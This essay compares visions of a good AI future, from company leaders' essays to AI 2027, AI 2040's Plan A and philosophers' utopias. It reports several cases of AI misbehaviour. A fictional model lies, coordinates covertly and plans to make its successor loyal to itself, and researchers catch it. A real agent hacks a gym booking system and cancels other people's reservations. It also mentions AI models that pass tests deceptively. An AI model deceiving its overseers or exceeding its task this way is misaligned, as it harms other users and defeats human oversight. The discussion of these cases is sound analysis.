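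In April 2026, OpenAI proposed expanding unemployment benefits, Medicaid and social security for workers whom AI permanently replaces, according to BestHub's *Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is Near*.

Altman has also used these hopes to argue for data centres. In a September 2025 post, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth. He added that nobody wants to choose between the two, "so let's go build". He gave no reason to think 10 gigawatts would be enough. If Amodei is right about biology, a cure would also require experiments that more computing power can't speed up.

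OpenAI's fullest recent statement is *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. Their examples of what AI might do are unusually ordinary, such as helping someone make sense of a medical bill or look after an ageing parent. Everyone on Earth would get a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They reject automating everything, which they call unfulfilling and dangerous, and say people would keep the job of "deciding what is worth doing". They want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

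The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that this position is a retreat. In October 2025, OpenAI was aiming to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. It now expects AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, alongside people. But an automated researcher is still one of its three main goals. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Altman predicted that presidents, chief executives and leading scientists would become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. If that happens, people may keep the right to decide while AI does much of the thinking behind the decisions.

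The essay doesn't say whether anyone will be paid for deciding what is worth doing. It promises everyone "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity, but doesn't guarantee that everyone will get one.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal agent, an AI system that works day and night on its owner's health, career, finances and hobbies. His own agent monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Everyone would also get a tutor with "a PhD in every subject" and tools for starting a business.

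Zuckerberg says that AI's greatest contribution will be invention rather than automation. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so people will do better to use it to create valuable new things than to replace workers. He predicts more jobs, many of them in very small companies, such as one-person studios designing toys or furniture. This prediction doesn't follow from limited computing power, because companies will use AI for whichever purpose is more profitable, which for many may be cutting wages. Zuckerberg partly concedes this when he says that the transition will be much harder if the firms automating office work take the lead.

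Zuckerberg criticises the industry's talk of doom. He can't understand why anyone who expects AI to destroy most jobs would "rush to build that future", and he suspects that people who call AI too dangerous to share are arguing for an extreme concentration of power. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as more worried about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". The usual answer to his first objection is that someone worse would otherwise build it first. He uses similar reasoning when he warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead.

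He thinks safety comes from a balance of power. People disagree about what is good, so no single AI system could be benevolent to everyone. If billions of people have agents that serve their owners' goals, the agents and owners will keep one another in check. Alignment then means making an agent loyal to its user. He argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so once billions of people use them, developers "will have solved alignment".

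But people also adopt products that work against their interests. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long term. Billions of people use such feeds, and Meta runs some of the largest.

A self-improving AI is an even harder case for the theory, as Zuckerberg acknowledges. He says such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power, so it would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. He proposes keeping a "significant majority" of computing power working for people, but on his own figure even 99% would barely be enough. The balance would hold only if rival systems made the same gains at about the same time. He mentions that possibility, and notes elsewhere that companies copy one another's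 innovations within months, but those months could matter a great deal if one system was improving itself.

Critics questioned Meta as well as Zuckerberg's argument. In Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Axios added that Meta promises agents so private that even Meta can't see the data, but its current policies let it train AI on nearly every interaction.

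Zuckerberg offers some practical commitments. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them, but they depend on Zuckerberg for their seats because he controls the company's shareholder votes. Meta has also set up a $1 billion fund for American communities near its data centres and promised that energy prices there won't rise, which at least addresses one of the public's main complaints.

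### The superintelligent lawyer and biological weapons

Zuckerberg's main example is a court case. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford better lawyers.

The example is persuasive because a trial is a contest between two sides, so the facts matter more when the lawyers are equally good. Trials also have a judge, and the losing side can usually appeal. But equality is hard to achieve even in court. Meta plans to give everyone a free version and auction extra computing power, so a large company could still buy more legal help than its opponent.

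Outside a courtroom, there may be no judge. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings. Giving every member a similar agent would not make the bookings fairer unless someone also secured the system and enforced its rules.

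Zuckerberg extends the argument to computer security, where it partly works. Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find a flaw, then send a fix to millions of machines, but attackers still have an advantage until people install it. Zuckerberg recognises this short-term problem and proposes that companies share unfinished models with the government and lend it engineers, so it can protect critical systems before a release.

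The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be repaired over the internet. Defenders have to notice an outbreak, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get people to take it. Even Amodei, who is very optimistic about medicine, accepts that this takes time. He notes that the first mRNA COVID vaccines took nine months to approve and thinks about two would have been possible, but a contagious disease can spread widely in two months. An attacker can also prepare in secret, needs to succeed only once, and may not fear punishment if willing to die. So a person who wants to start an epidemic and a person who wants to stop it are not equally powerful, even if they have identical AI systems.

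Zuckerberg discusses this risk separately and says it calls for "additional humility". He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious harm, perhaps because there is little money in it. But past attacks may also have been rare because the work was difficult, and expert AI help could make it easier. He also expects governments to control physical materials more easily than knowledge, which is a stronger point because someone with perfect instructions still needs ingredients and equipment. He wants faster approval of new treatments, and says that companies should adjust their strategy if harmful examples appear. But the first example might be an epidemic, and Meta can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

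In this part of the essay, Zuckerberg no longer relies on equal access. He says that those who defend society must always have more power and resources than those who threaten it, and in some cases more advanced models. That aim is reasonable, but it requires someone to decide who the defenders are and to keep some capabilities from everyone else.

### Musk, Hassabis and Nadella

Other leaders have described the future in less detail. Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI might be smarter than any single human "as soon as next year", and probably smarter than all humans together by the 2030s, according to Axios' guide. These forecasts describe what AI will be able to do without explaining what would be good about it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came close to Amodei's view when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within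 reach in the next decade or so.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, worries more about which companies will gain. In June 2026 he warned that the dominance of AI could "hollow out entire industries", and compared the present to the early years of globalisation (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). He wants the benefits to reach society and not just a few firms "eating up the economy" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*). He proposes that each company build its own "learning loops", in which its employees' expertise and its AI systems improve each other (Kanchwala, *'You Can Never Offload Human Learning'*).

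Nadella's newest essay, from December 2026, is about costs. He advises companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they choose a model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*. This is more practical than a vision of space colonies, but it is mainly advice for businesses, many of them Microsoft customers, and it offers little to someone wondering whether their employer will still need them.

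### How the visions compare

| | Andreessen | Amodei | Altman | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | Growth, population, lives saved | Health most of all, then poverty | Cheap intelligence and energy, faster science | Personal help, invention, small businesses |
| How people earn a living | Markets keep creating work | Jobs at first, no clear answer later | Many jobs go, new ones appear | More jobs, often in tiny companies |
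| Who decides | Buyers and sellers | Democracies, which must stay ahead | Users, within limits set by society | Individuals, through their agents |
| How the gains are shared | Through markets | By deliberate effort from companies and governments | Cheap access, a stronger safety net | Free access, with extra computing power at auction |
| What must go right on safety first | Nothing, since delay is the danger | Alignment, which he assumes | Alignment, then wide release | Wide release, which creates the balance |

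Altman and Zuckerberg now both say they want to put advanced AI in everyone's hands. On a podcast in October 2026, Altman argued against a single superintelligence (Michael Parekh, 2026). But having access to AI is not the same as having an income. If everyone has an equally good AI designer, designing furniture with AI won't earn anyone much. People who also have savings, customers or a good idea will do better.

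The two men differ more on safety, at least on paper. Altman's 2025 essay puts alignment before wide release, whereas Zuckerberg expects wide use to produce alignment. In practice the difference is smaller. Altman told David Senra in August 2026 that he feared both losing control of AI and concentrating power to prevent that. He said companies make AI safer by releasing it, studying what goes wrong and correcting it, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). That method works for mistakes people can survive and learn from, but it is much less suited to the loss of control he fears.

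The essays also offer little to people who don't want this future. Amodei worries that those who refuse AI's benefits could fall behind and become an underclass. He rules out forcing them to accept those benefits and hopes most will change their minds. Altman expects many people to keep living much as they do now. 404 Media complains that Zuckerberg never considers that someone might not want an agent working on their hobbies. *Built for broad benefit* offers the most support to Americans who want AI development to slow down. It proposes an international body that could slow it, but Altman and Pachocki don't say who would run that body or what would make a company obey.

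## What futures have people outside the companies described?

Researchers, charities and philosophers have also described futures with advanced AI, and they generally say more than company leaders about how the world gets there and who controls the AI along the way. They disagree about whether anyone should describe a finished world. Some have written year-by-year histories of the 2030s, while others think nobody knows yet what the best future would contain, so they propose ways to keep the choice open.

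### Worlds set in 2045

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 *Worldbuilding competition* specified much of the happy ending in advance. Every entry had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI, in a world that had avoided major wars and other global catastrophes. The United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. Entrants had to work out how the world reached that point. Each team submitted a timeline with events and a statistic for each year from 2022, two stories about an ordinary day in someone's life, answers to set questions, and a piece of art, video or music.

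The entrants had very different ideas about who should control AI. In "Core Central", one central AGI system governs the world, which eventually moves beyond nation states. The entry won second prize for a team of Cambridge researchers, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Another entry, "To Light", as described in the Future of Life Institute's podcast about it, relies on radical transparency for safety, with tests that reveal what an AI system really intends before anyone releases it. Such tests would solve one of the hardest problems in alignment, so a world that has them is already past much of the danger.

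One entrant told the Future of Life Institute that the good outcome in their story was "extremely contrived". They expected AGI to come much more slowly, and thought humanity would be very unlikely to handle it well enough to survive if it didn't. Since the rules required both early AGI and a bright future, the entries are better evidence of what the entrants wanted than of what they expected.

The contest offered up to $100,000 in prizes and drew 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries. The institute turned winning worlds into a podcast series, but its contest page doesn't include audience figures.

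The Future of Life Institute's later project, *Tomorrow's AI*, is an interactive website with 13 scenarios. The institute says they show AI changing the world "for better or worse", so the site is partly a set of warnings. It invites readers to decide which paths to pursue. The institute announced the site in its newsletter, which has more than 70,000 subscribers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read the scenarios.

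### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

A much better-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance. It is best known for forecasting a race that ends in human extinction, but it also has a second ending, in which people slow down and survive.

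The two endings divide in the autumn of 2027, when a fictional American company called OpenBrain has reason to suspect that its best AI system is working against it. In the second ending, the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then takes these steps:

1. It cuts the private channel through which half a million copies of the system coordinate, so they have to write to one another in English.
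2. Researchers question isolated copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They discover that the system has been planning to make its successor loyal to itself, and the company shuts it down.
3. The company trains a weaker model that reasons in readable English. This model is also misaligned, but people can see what it is planning.
4. Researchers try different training methods on it and read its reasoning to find out which goals took hold. They use what they learn to train a second model that is aligned.
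5. Each trusted model helps them check a more powerful one.

In this ending, the company has an aligned model by January 2028 and superintelligence by April. By then, AI systems are writing most of the safety tests and the human researchers can no longer keep up. The authors call their technical assumptions optimistic. In his 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said that aligning a mind smarter than its makers would obviously take more than three months, which is about how long it takes in this ending.

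In this scenario, life improves enormously for most people. Diseases disappear, poverty ends even in developing countries, and governments pay a generous basic income. Inequality also soars, a superintelligent surveillance system watches everyone, and the United States dominates a new world government. A committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials controls the AI. It might eventually surrender its power to Congress and the public, or might keep it for ever.

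*AI 2027* doesn't recommend the path it describes to a good outcome. In a footnote, it says that this ending was harder to write than the disastrous one, because it required steering events towards a good outcome. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and asks the companies to publish a ten-page scenario of their own. None of the company essays, not even Amodei's, comes close to such a scenario.

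### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published the future it does recommend. *AI 2040* calls its scenario "Plan A" and the "least bad plan we currently know of". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how it would in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so inspectors can track every new one. Investigators trace older chips through sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that data centres use. Both countries then move their chips to registered data centres, where each can check what the other is doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would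 cost less than $10 billion.

Under the plan, each side could find an estimated 98.5% of the other's chips. The plan assumes that China uses the undetected 1.5% for a secret military AI project. By its calculations, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan has a deadline. Treaties also tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups build dangerous systems, so Alexander thinks that going too slowly is also dangerous.

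Under the plan, companies keep improving their models beneath a shared limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and other AI systems watch them. If this work succeeds, in about 2040 governments give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Kokotajlo adds that companies should publish their AI research. He also says that if the deal collapses, both countries should destroy any data centres built after it was made, so that a new race doesn't start with far more computing power than the old one.

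*AI 2040* is also much more specific than the company essays about how people would live. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Growth alone can't account for that 64-fold rise in two years, because the plan limits economic growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo expects people to be very comfortable materially but finds the social effects hard to predict. *AI 2040* explains how people would get an income, which Altman and Zuckerberg leave open, but almost nobody would have a job, and many Americans may find that hard to see as good news.

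One weakness of the plan is that it takes good political decisions for granted. Alexander acknowledges that America makes only good choices in the story, though other countries act in their own interests. Later in the scenario, trustworthy AI forecasts help voters and politicians choose well. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a president who accepted the danger might take over the AI companies, which would be popular and much easier to explain.

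Other readers want a longer or complete halt. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that inspecting large data centres won't prevent this. The reader wanted legal limits on sharing AI research. One author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant said that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. The AI Futures Project includes a longer pause, "Plan S", as an option, and one author said it might even be better than Plan A.

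They put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Overall, he expects that people will not solve the problems in time.

Axios' *First look* (2026) and Semafor covered the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, but the project's announcement included no readership figure. Press coverage is also weak evidence of whether officials will use the plan. One commenter in a forum thread about it said they had always struggled to see who such scenarios were for, and suspected that much of this one was too strange to persuade politicians.

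### Directions and destinations

Plan A has a date for almost everything. Many philosophers would rather not specify so much. The 2026 essay *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* distinguishes visions that name a destination from those that name a "generator", meaning a process or set of conditions that should produce good results. It sorts the main proposals into five overlapping groups:

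| Kind of future | What it proposes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and cooperation | AI creates so much wealth that fighting over it makes no sense, and makes deals easy to negotiate | Nobody gains a decisive lead first, and attacking others is costly |
| Liberal pluralism | Groups live by their own values, and anyone can leave | Something strong enough to protect the right to leave |
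| Waypoints | People put off permanent choices until they understand more | Institutions that keep options open without becoming permanent rulers |
| Cosmic bargains | Superintelligent AI leaves humanity a secure share of the universe | The AI has a reason to make the deal and keep it |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly | A way to check the AI's answer |

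The first three groups are generators, while a cosmic bargain is a destination because it settles the future once. Plan A is hard to classify because it is almost entirely about how to reach a future.

The philosopher William MacAskill has done much of the work on waypoints. In his *Better Futures* series he argues that people could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still end up with a future far worse than it might have been. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, from that series, suggests delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path. The first task on his list is to prevent autocracy after AGI. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a version of the same essay, explains that superintelligence tends to concentrate power because human labour soon becomes worthless. Rulers have usually needed workers, soldiers and officials who could refuse to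 cooperate, but a ruler with loyal AI might not need them.

MacAskill has since used the word "viatopia" for a society that is on track for an excellent future but hasn't chosen which one. The case for it is that people have often been confidently wrong about morality. If past societies had been able to make their values permanent, some terrible mistakes could never have been corrected.

But to be safe enough for a long period of reflection, a society might first need to make permanent decisions about how to govern the world, who may colonise space and which AI systems to allow. Those are the questions people were supposed to reflect on. Someone would also have to decide when the reflection was over. Constitutions offer a partial model because they are difficult but not impossible to amend, though a superintelligent enforcer could prevent any amendment.

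Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" that people speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. The Future of Life Institute explains the name of this approach, "d/acc", as decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. If protecting a community is easier than attacking it, many communities can live as they choose without one powerful authority to keep the peace. A podcast from the institute compares d/acc with "tool AI", a proposal that puts more weight on human oversight and democratic control of AI systems.

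Under d/acc, as in Zuckerberg's balance of power, many people would control AI, but Buterin also wants developers to choose which technologies come first. Equal access does little against epidemics, but developing better detection and faster vaccines early could help. The approach fails if attack remains easier than defence whatever developers do. *Mapping Positive Visions* favours pluralism supported by defensive technology, but concedes that centralised power might be unavoidable if attack stays easier. Pluralism also requires wide access to AI, which makes misuse easier.

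Much of the argument about which future to aim for comes from factual disagreements like this one. People will accept more concentrated power if they mainly fear terrorists with AI, and more disorder if they mainly fear dictators with it. Almost every group in the table would benefit from better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking whether others keep their promises, and Plan A also depends on such tools.

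Directions avoid committing people to a mistaken ideal, but they can also leave out the most dangerous years. *Mapping Positive Visions* criticises most positive visions, whatever their kind, for describing a stable world without explaining how people get through the period when AI is advancing quickly, institutions aren't ready and rivals are scrambling for power. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped to organise a workshop on life after AGI, went further in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), saying that nobody had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights survive.

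Plan A appeared after those remarks and covers the years before 2040 at length. For the years afterwards, it comes closer to what Duvenaud described. One *AI 2040* author wrote that by then people should mostly hand the remaining questions to AI systems, and acknowledged that making AI good enough at philosophy for this may be very difficult.

MacAskill's and Buterin's ideas have influenced other writers on the future of AI. *Mapping Positive Visions* draws on both, and the Foresight Institute built one of its two "AI Pathways" scenarios around d/acc. Nobody seems to have measured whether either idea has reached the wider public or changed any government's policy.

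### Wellbeing and public institutions

In a 2024 essay for The Gradient, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo start from how people's lives are going now. They think developers can work with things that most people consider part of a good life, such as close relationships, engaging work and a sense of growth, even if philosophers and psychologists never agree on what wellbeing is. They want researchers to measure how AI affects these things, and companies to train and sell AI that improves them.

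Their example is autonomy, which they would measure at four levels:

- **Capabilities:** whether a model can tell how skilled a person is and what that person is trying to achieve.
- **Behaviour:** whether it asks questions that help people think, or just hands them the answer.
- **Usage:** whether people use it to help with tasks they find meaningful, or to replace those tasks.
- **Impact:** whether people feel more capable afterwards.

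Companies often train models on ratings of which answer people prefer at the time. Lehman and Ngo would add ratings from therapists and counsellors, who have seen what helps people over many years. They also want research into short-term signs of long-term wellbeing, because nobody can wait decades to find out whether a chatbot's advice was good.

Lehman and Ngo recognise that measures can backfire. If a measure of happiness ignored autonomy, AI might make people content by taking decisions away from them. They propose using many imperfect measures, revising them often and not training models directly to maximise any of them. They would also let different communities write their own principles for AI, and have outsiders publish test results. But the companies would still train the most capable models, and some make more money when people spend longer using their products. Lehman and Ngo say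 that regulation, public pressure or competition may be needed to change this.

Schneier and Sanders offer scientists a more modest vision, based largely on things AI already does. Their examples include translation for marginalised sign languages and indigenous African languages, and systems that help policymakers consider many people's views. They want AI to spread power instead of concentrating it, and they ask scientists to reform the AI industry, document harmful uses, use AI to help communities, and prepare universities and democratic institutions for change.

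People can judge these proposals without believing in superintelligence, for example by looking at a translation tool and deciding whether it helps. The proposals also leave control with researchers, communities and public institutions, which may appeal to the many Americans who distrust AI companies. They are much less useful as a guide to a world with very powerful AI. Wellbeing tests can't be trusted if a system behaves well only during testing, and proposals for better public services don't explain how people will earn a living once AI can do most jobs. There are no figures on how many people read either essay or whether any company acted on it.

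### Life after scarcity

If people solved alignment, stayed in charge and shared the wealth, they would still have to find something to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about this in 2024, *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*. He had already approached the subject in 2008 in "Letter from Utopia", a short piece in the voice of someone living in a posthuman future.

Philosophical accounts of the future tend to begin after the dangerous period is over. They offer little help with reaching a good future or controlling AI, but they can help people decide whether they want such a future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, wrote a series of essays in 2009 on what would make a utopia worth living in. He argued that comfort would not be enough and that people would also need challenge, novelty, real effort and real stakes. The philosopher David Pearce hopes to end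 suffering by redesigning the biology that produces it, so that different degrees of happiness would guide future minds instead of pleasure and pain.

More wealth can't satisfy every wish, because some goods are valuable only when other people don't have them. *AI 2027* gives penthouses in Manhattan as an example, and status is another. It also raises the concern that people with every material comfort might do little except consume. In its story, some people do that and are happy enough, while others turn to religion or reject consumerism. Most ask the superintelligent adviser on their phone what to do with their lives.

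One proposal, "stratified utopia", tries to satisfy people who want very different things. Some care most about family, parties and sacred places, which need only the Earth and perhaps the solar system. Others want as much value as possible to exist, wherever it is, and care mainly about distant galaxies. Because they want different parts of the universe, both could get nearly everything they want. This works less well when two groups want the same city or holy site.

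### Disaster and flourishing

*Mapping Positive Visions* says that people seem to agree more easily about what counts as disaster than about flourishing. A reader of MacAskill's essay says much the same and calls it an empirical claim. Neither offers data, but the visions provide a rough test of the claim.

They support the remark in the obvious cases. None of these writers wants mass death or a permanent dictatorship, but they disagree about whether people should merge with AI, settle other galaxies or stay much as they are.

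People outside the companies also disagree about whether some futures would be disasters. *Mapping Positive Visions* leaves out futures in which humanity gives way to AI successors, because some people consider this a success and others a devastating loss. Plan A gives aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons, while in another vision from the same survey, any future in which people hand over their decisions is worse than one in which they keep them. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was meant to be the better one, with humans staying in control. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the whole scenario as ending in either extinction or an "irreversible concentration of power", so even the slowdown ending looks like a catastrophe to some readers.

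The writers also agree about flourishing more than the remark suggests. Nearly all of them want people to have good health and enough money, and few people would object to Lehman and Ngo's list of what makes a life go well. Their serious disagreements are about who holds power and how far people should change, and these affect their ideas of disaster as much as their ideas of flourishing.

Disaster may also look easier to agree on because people usually describe it in less detail. "Extinction" is a single word, while a contest entry about 2045 includes a timeline, two stories and dozens of choices that a reader might dislike. A fair survey would describe good and bad futures at the same length and ask the same people to judge both.

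## Why is a good future hard to describe?

Novelists, philosophers and religious writers had trouble making a better world sound attractive long before anyone tried it with AI. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published under the name John Freeman in the British left-wing weekly *Tribune* in 1943, George Orwell argued that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. He observed that preachers could frighten a congregation with detailed accounts of hell but fell back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss" to describe heaven. Two later writers who worry about AI also addressed the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky in his "Fun Theory" essays of 2008–2009 and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in 2021. They agree with Orwell that utopias sound unappealing, but not about what that implies about the future itself.

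### Happiness as relief

Orwell's main example is the poor Cratchit family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Their Christmas dinner sounds happy because they so rarely have a full meal. "The wolf is at the door, but he is wagging his tail," Orwell wrote. If they ate goose every day, the scene would lose its force. He compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache.

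The same habit explains why ideas of paradise change. When most people were overworked, they imagined heaven as a place of endless rest. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) points out that a tired peasant would be delighted to hear he never had to work again, but might be bored two months later. It advises writers to describe a typical day for someone who has lived in the better world for a while.

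Descriptions of happiness may need contrast even if happiness itself doesn't. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky says he has never heard that people born unable to feel pain find a shortage of pleasure unbearable. Most people also go years without a disaster and don't miss it, though a novel in which nothing went wrong would be painful to read. So a dull description is weak evidence that the future it describes would be dull to live in.

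But Yudkowsky also thinks the dullness can be a useful warning. He once imagined advanced AI as a safe genie that granted people's wishes, and he couldn't think of a story to set in that world, because anyone with a problem would wish it away. He later decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, and that he might have realized this earlier from his failure to find a story.

### One picture for everyone

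*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (Karnofsky, 2021) discusses *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose their own jobs, and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thinks each sentence of the description sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, yet he pictures fake smiles and people half-heartedly playing tennis while wondering what it is all for. The community sounds worse with more detail, since it also raises children communally and frowns on saying thank you.

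An author can show only a few ways of living, and each will suit only some readers. The rest see a world in which everyone has to share the author's tastes. Karnofsky suspects this is why so many utopias seem totalitarian, and why Aldous Huxley needed to add so little to turn one into the dystopia of *Brave New World*.

Karnofsky tried to measure the problem by asking several hundred people online to rate descriptions of utopias, some from books and some his own. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. In the most popular one, people could do whatever they liked as long as they left others alone. One built around government scored very poorly, although most of the respondents were on the political left. However, everyone in the most popular utopia was also wealthy and fulfilled and had strong friendships, so freedom may not have been what people liked about it. An average a little below 4 could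 also mean mild approval, which is a decent result for a one-paragraph description of an imaginary country.

A description that leaves out daily life avoids imposing one taste, but gives readers nothing to picture. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to avoid both problems by imagining a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without evils such as disease and hunger, another to constant pleasure, and two to worlds in between. People can return later and try another door. Yudkowsky argues in his essays that more choice can make life worse, which is an objection to this kind of solution. People dwell on the options they gave up, and if one door leads to something dangerously addictive, they have to resist it every day.

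### Purpose without need

If machines meet every need, people may wonder what purpose they have left. A video game isn't always better when it gets easier, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a life. He would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. He would also keep vastly superior minds out of people's own pursuits, because most people dislike being overshadowed. That condition is hard to square with the plans of company leaders who want to give everyone access to superintelligence.

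In their essay on positive visions, Rudolf and Florence accept that adversity is one of the greatest sources of meaning, and give the examples of soldiers on D-Day and a poor parent working three jobs to support four children. They conclude that a good future "will be shallower, in a sense", but think the reduction in suffering is worth it. To show that people can live well without scarcity, they point to the Victorian upper class, wealthy start-up founders around San Francisco, and Burning Man, a week-long festival in the desert.

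These examples are less reassuring than they look. Victorian aristocrats had servants, and much of their status came from being richer than other people, a source of status that disappears when everyone is rich. Burning Man lasts a week, so its visitors, like the Cratchits, enjoy a break from ordinary life.

Orwell argued that socialists had named the wrong goal. People had gone to prison and died in civil wars for a world in which human beings loved one another instead of swindling and murdering one another, not for a centrally heated paradise. Happiness might or might not follow. That goal gives people a purpose now, but it leaves open what they would do after they succeeded.

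### Strange worlds and familiar losses

Even changes for the better can be frightening when many arrive at once. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but parts of it would disgust and frighten him, including some of the improvements. Karnofsky notes that people who live through such changes one at a time may be comfortable with all of them. For example, many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters in Huxley's *Brave New World* do, but nobody forces those who prefer monogamy to join in. Readers of a story set decades ahead have to accept all the changes at once.

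A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how anyone knows that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified. The question is fair because bad changes are shocking too, and Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying bad arguments. As an exercise, he invented a world meant to offend him. It had no textbooks, and talking about science in public was bad manners because it spoiled other people's discoveries. He was soon half persuaded that this would be an improvement, though that may be partly because the idea was his own.

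People also find losses easier to picture than gains. If a company promises that AI will make services cheaper, a bookkeeper can picture the desk she will have to clear, while the savings will be spread thinly across millions of strangers. Losses also hurt more. *Serious Stories* reports the usual experimental result that losing $50 or a coffee mug hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining it pleases. At that ratio, a person would risk losing $50 only for an equal chance of winning at least $100 to $125. The ratio may not carry over to a whole economy, but the bookkeeper is in a worse position than the gambler because she may bear the loss while others get the gain.

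### One patient's year

Karnofsky's survey contains a hint about how to do better. Although no complete utopia reached 4 out of 5, single improvements such as "no one goes hungry" scored 4.5 or more. His most cautious utopia is today's world with one difference, which is that cancer doesn't exist. An author can treat the promise that "AI will cure most diseases" in the same way, by changing one thing in the life of one invented patient:

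> Denise Kowalski drives a school bus in Toledo, Ohio. In January 2036, a routine blood test finds cancer in her pancreas. The same disease killed her father eleven weeks after his diagnosis. An AI system designs a drug for her tumour, and her doctor gives her the first dose in March. She feels terrible for most of April and misses six weeks of work. Her insurance pays all but $300. In September her scan is clear, and in December she is driving her route and complaining about the heater.

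This is probably more persuasive than the slogan. Her father's death provides the contrast that Orwell thought happiness needed. Toledo is still recognizable, so the future isn't alien, and nobody has to share Denise's tastes to be glad for her. She has a job to go back to, and her broken heater fits the request of a student quoted in Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?* for "a world with the perfect amount of imperfection".

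The story is also much easier to prove wrong. "AI will cure most diseases" has no date and doesn't define a cure, so a believer can always say that the cures are on their way. Denise's year makes several claims that people could check:

| What the story says | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A routine blood test finds pancreatic cancer early | Trials in which the test misses most early tumours, or alarms many healthy people |
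| AI designs a drug for one person's tumour within about two months | Such drugs still take years in 2036 |
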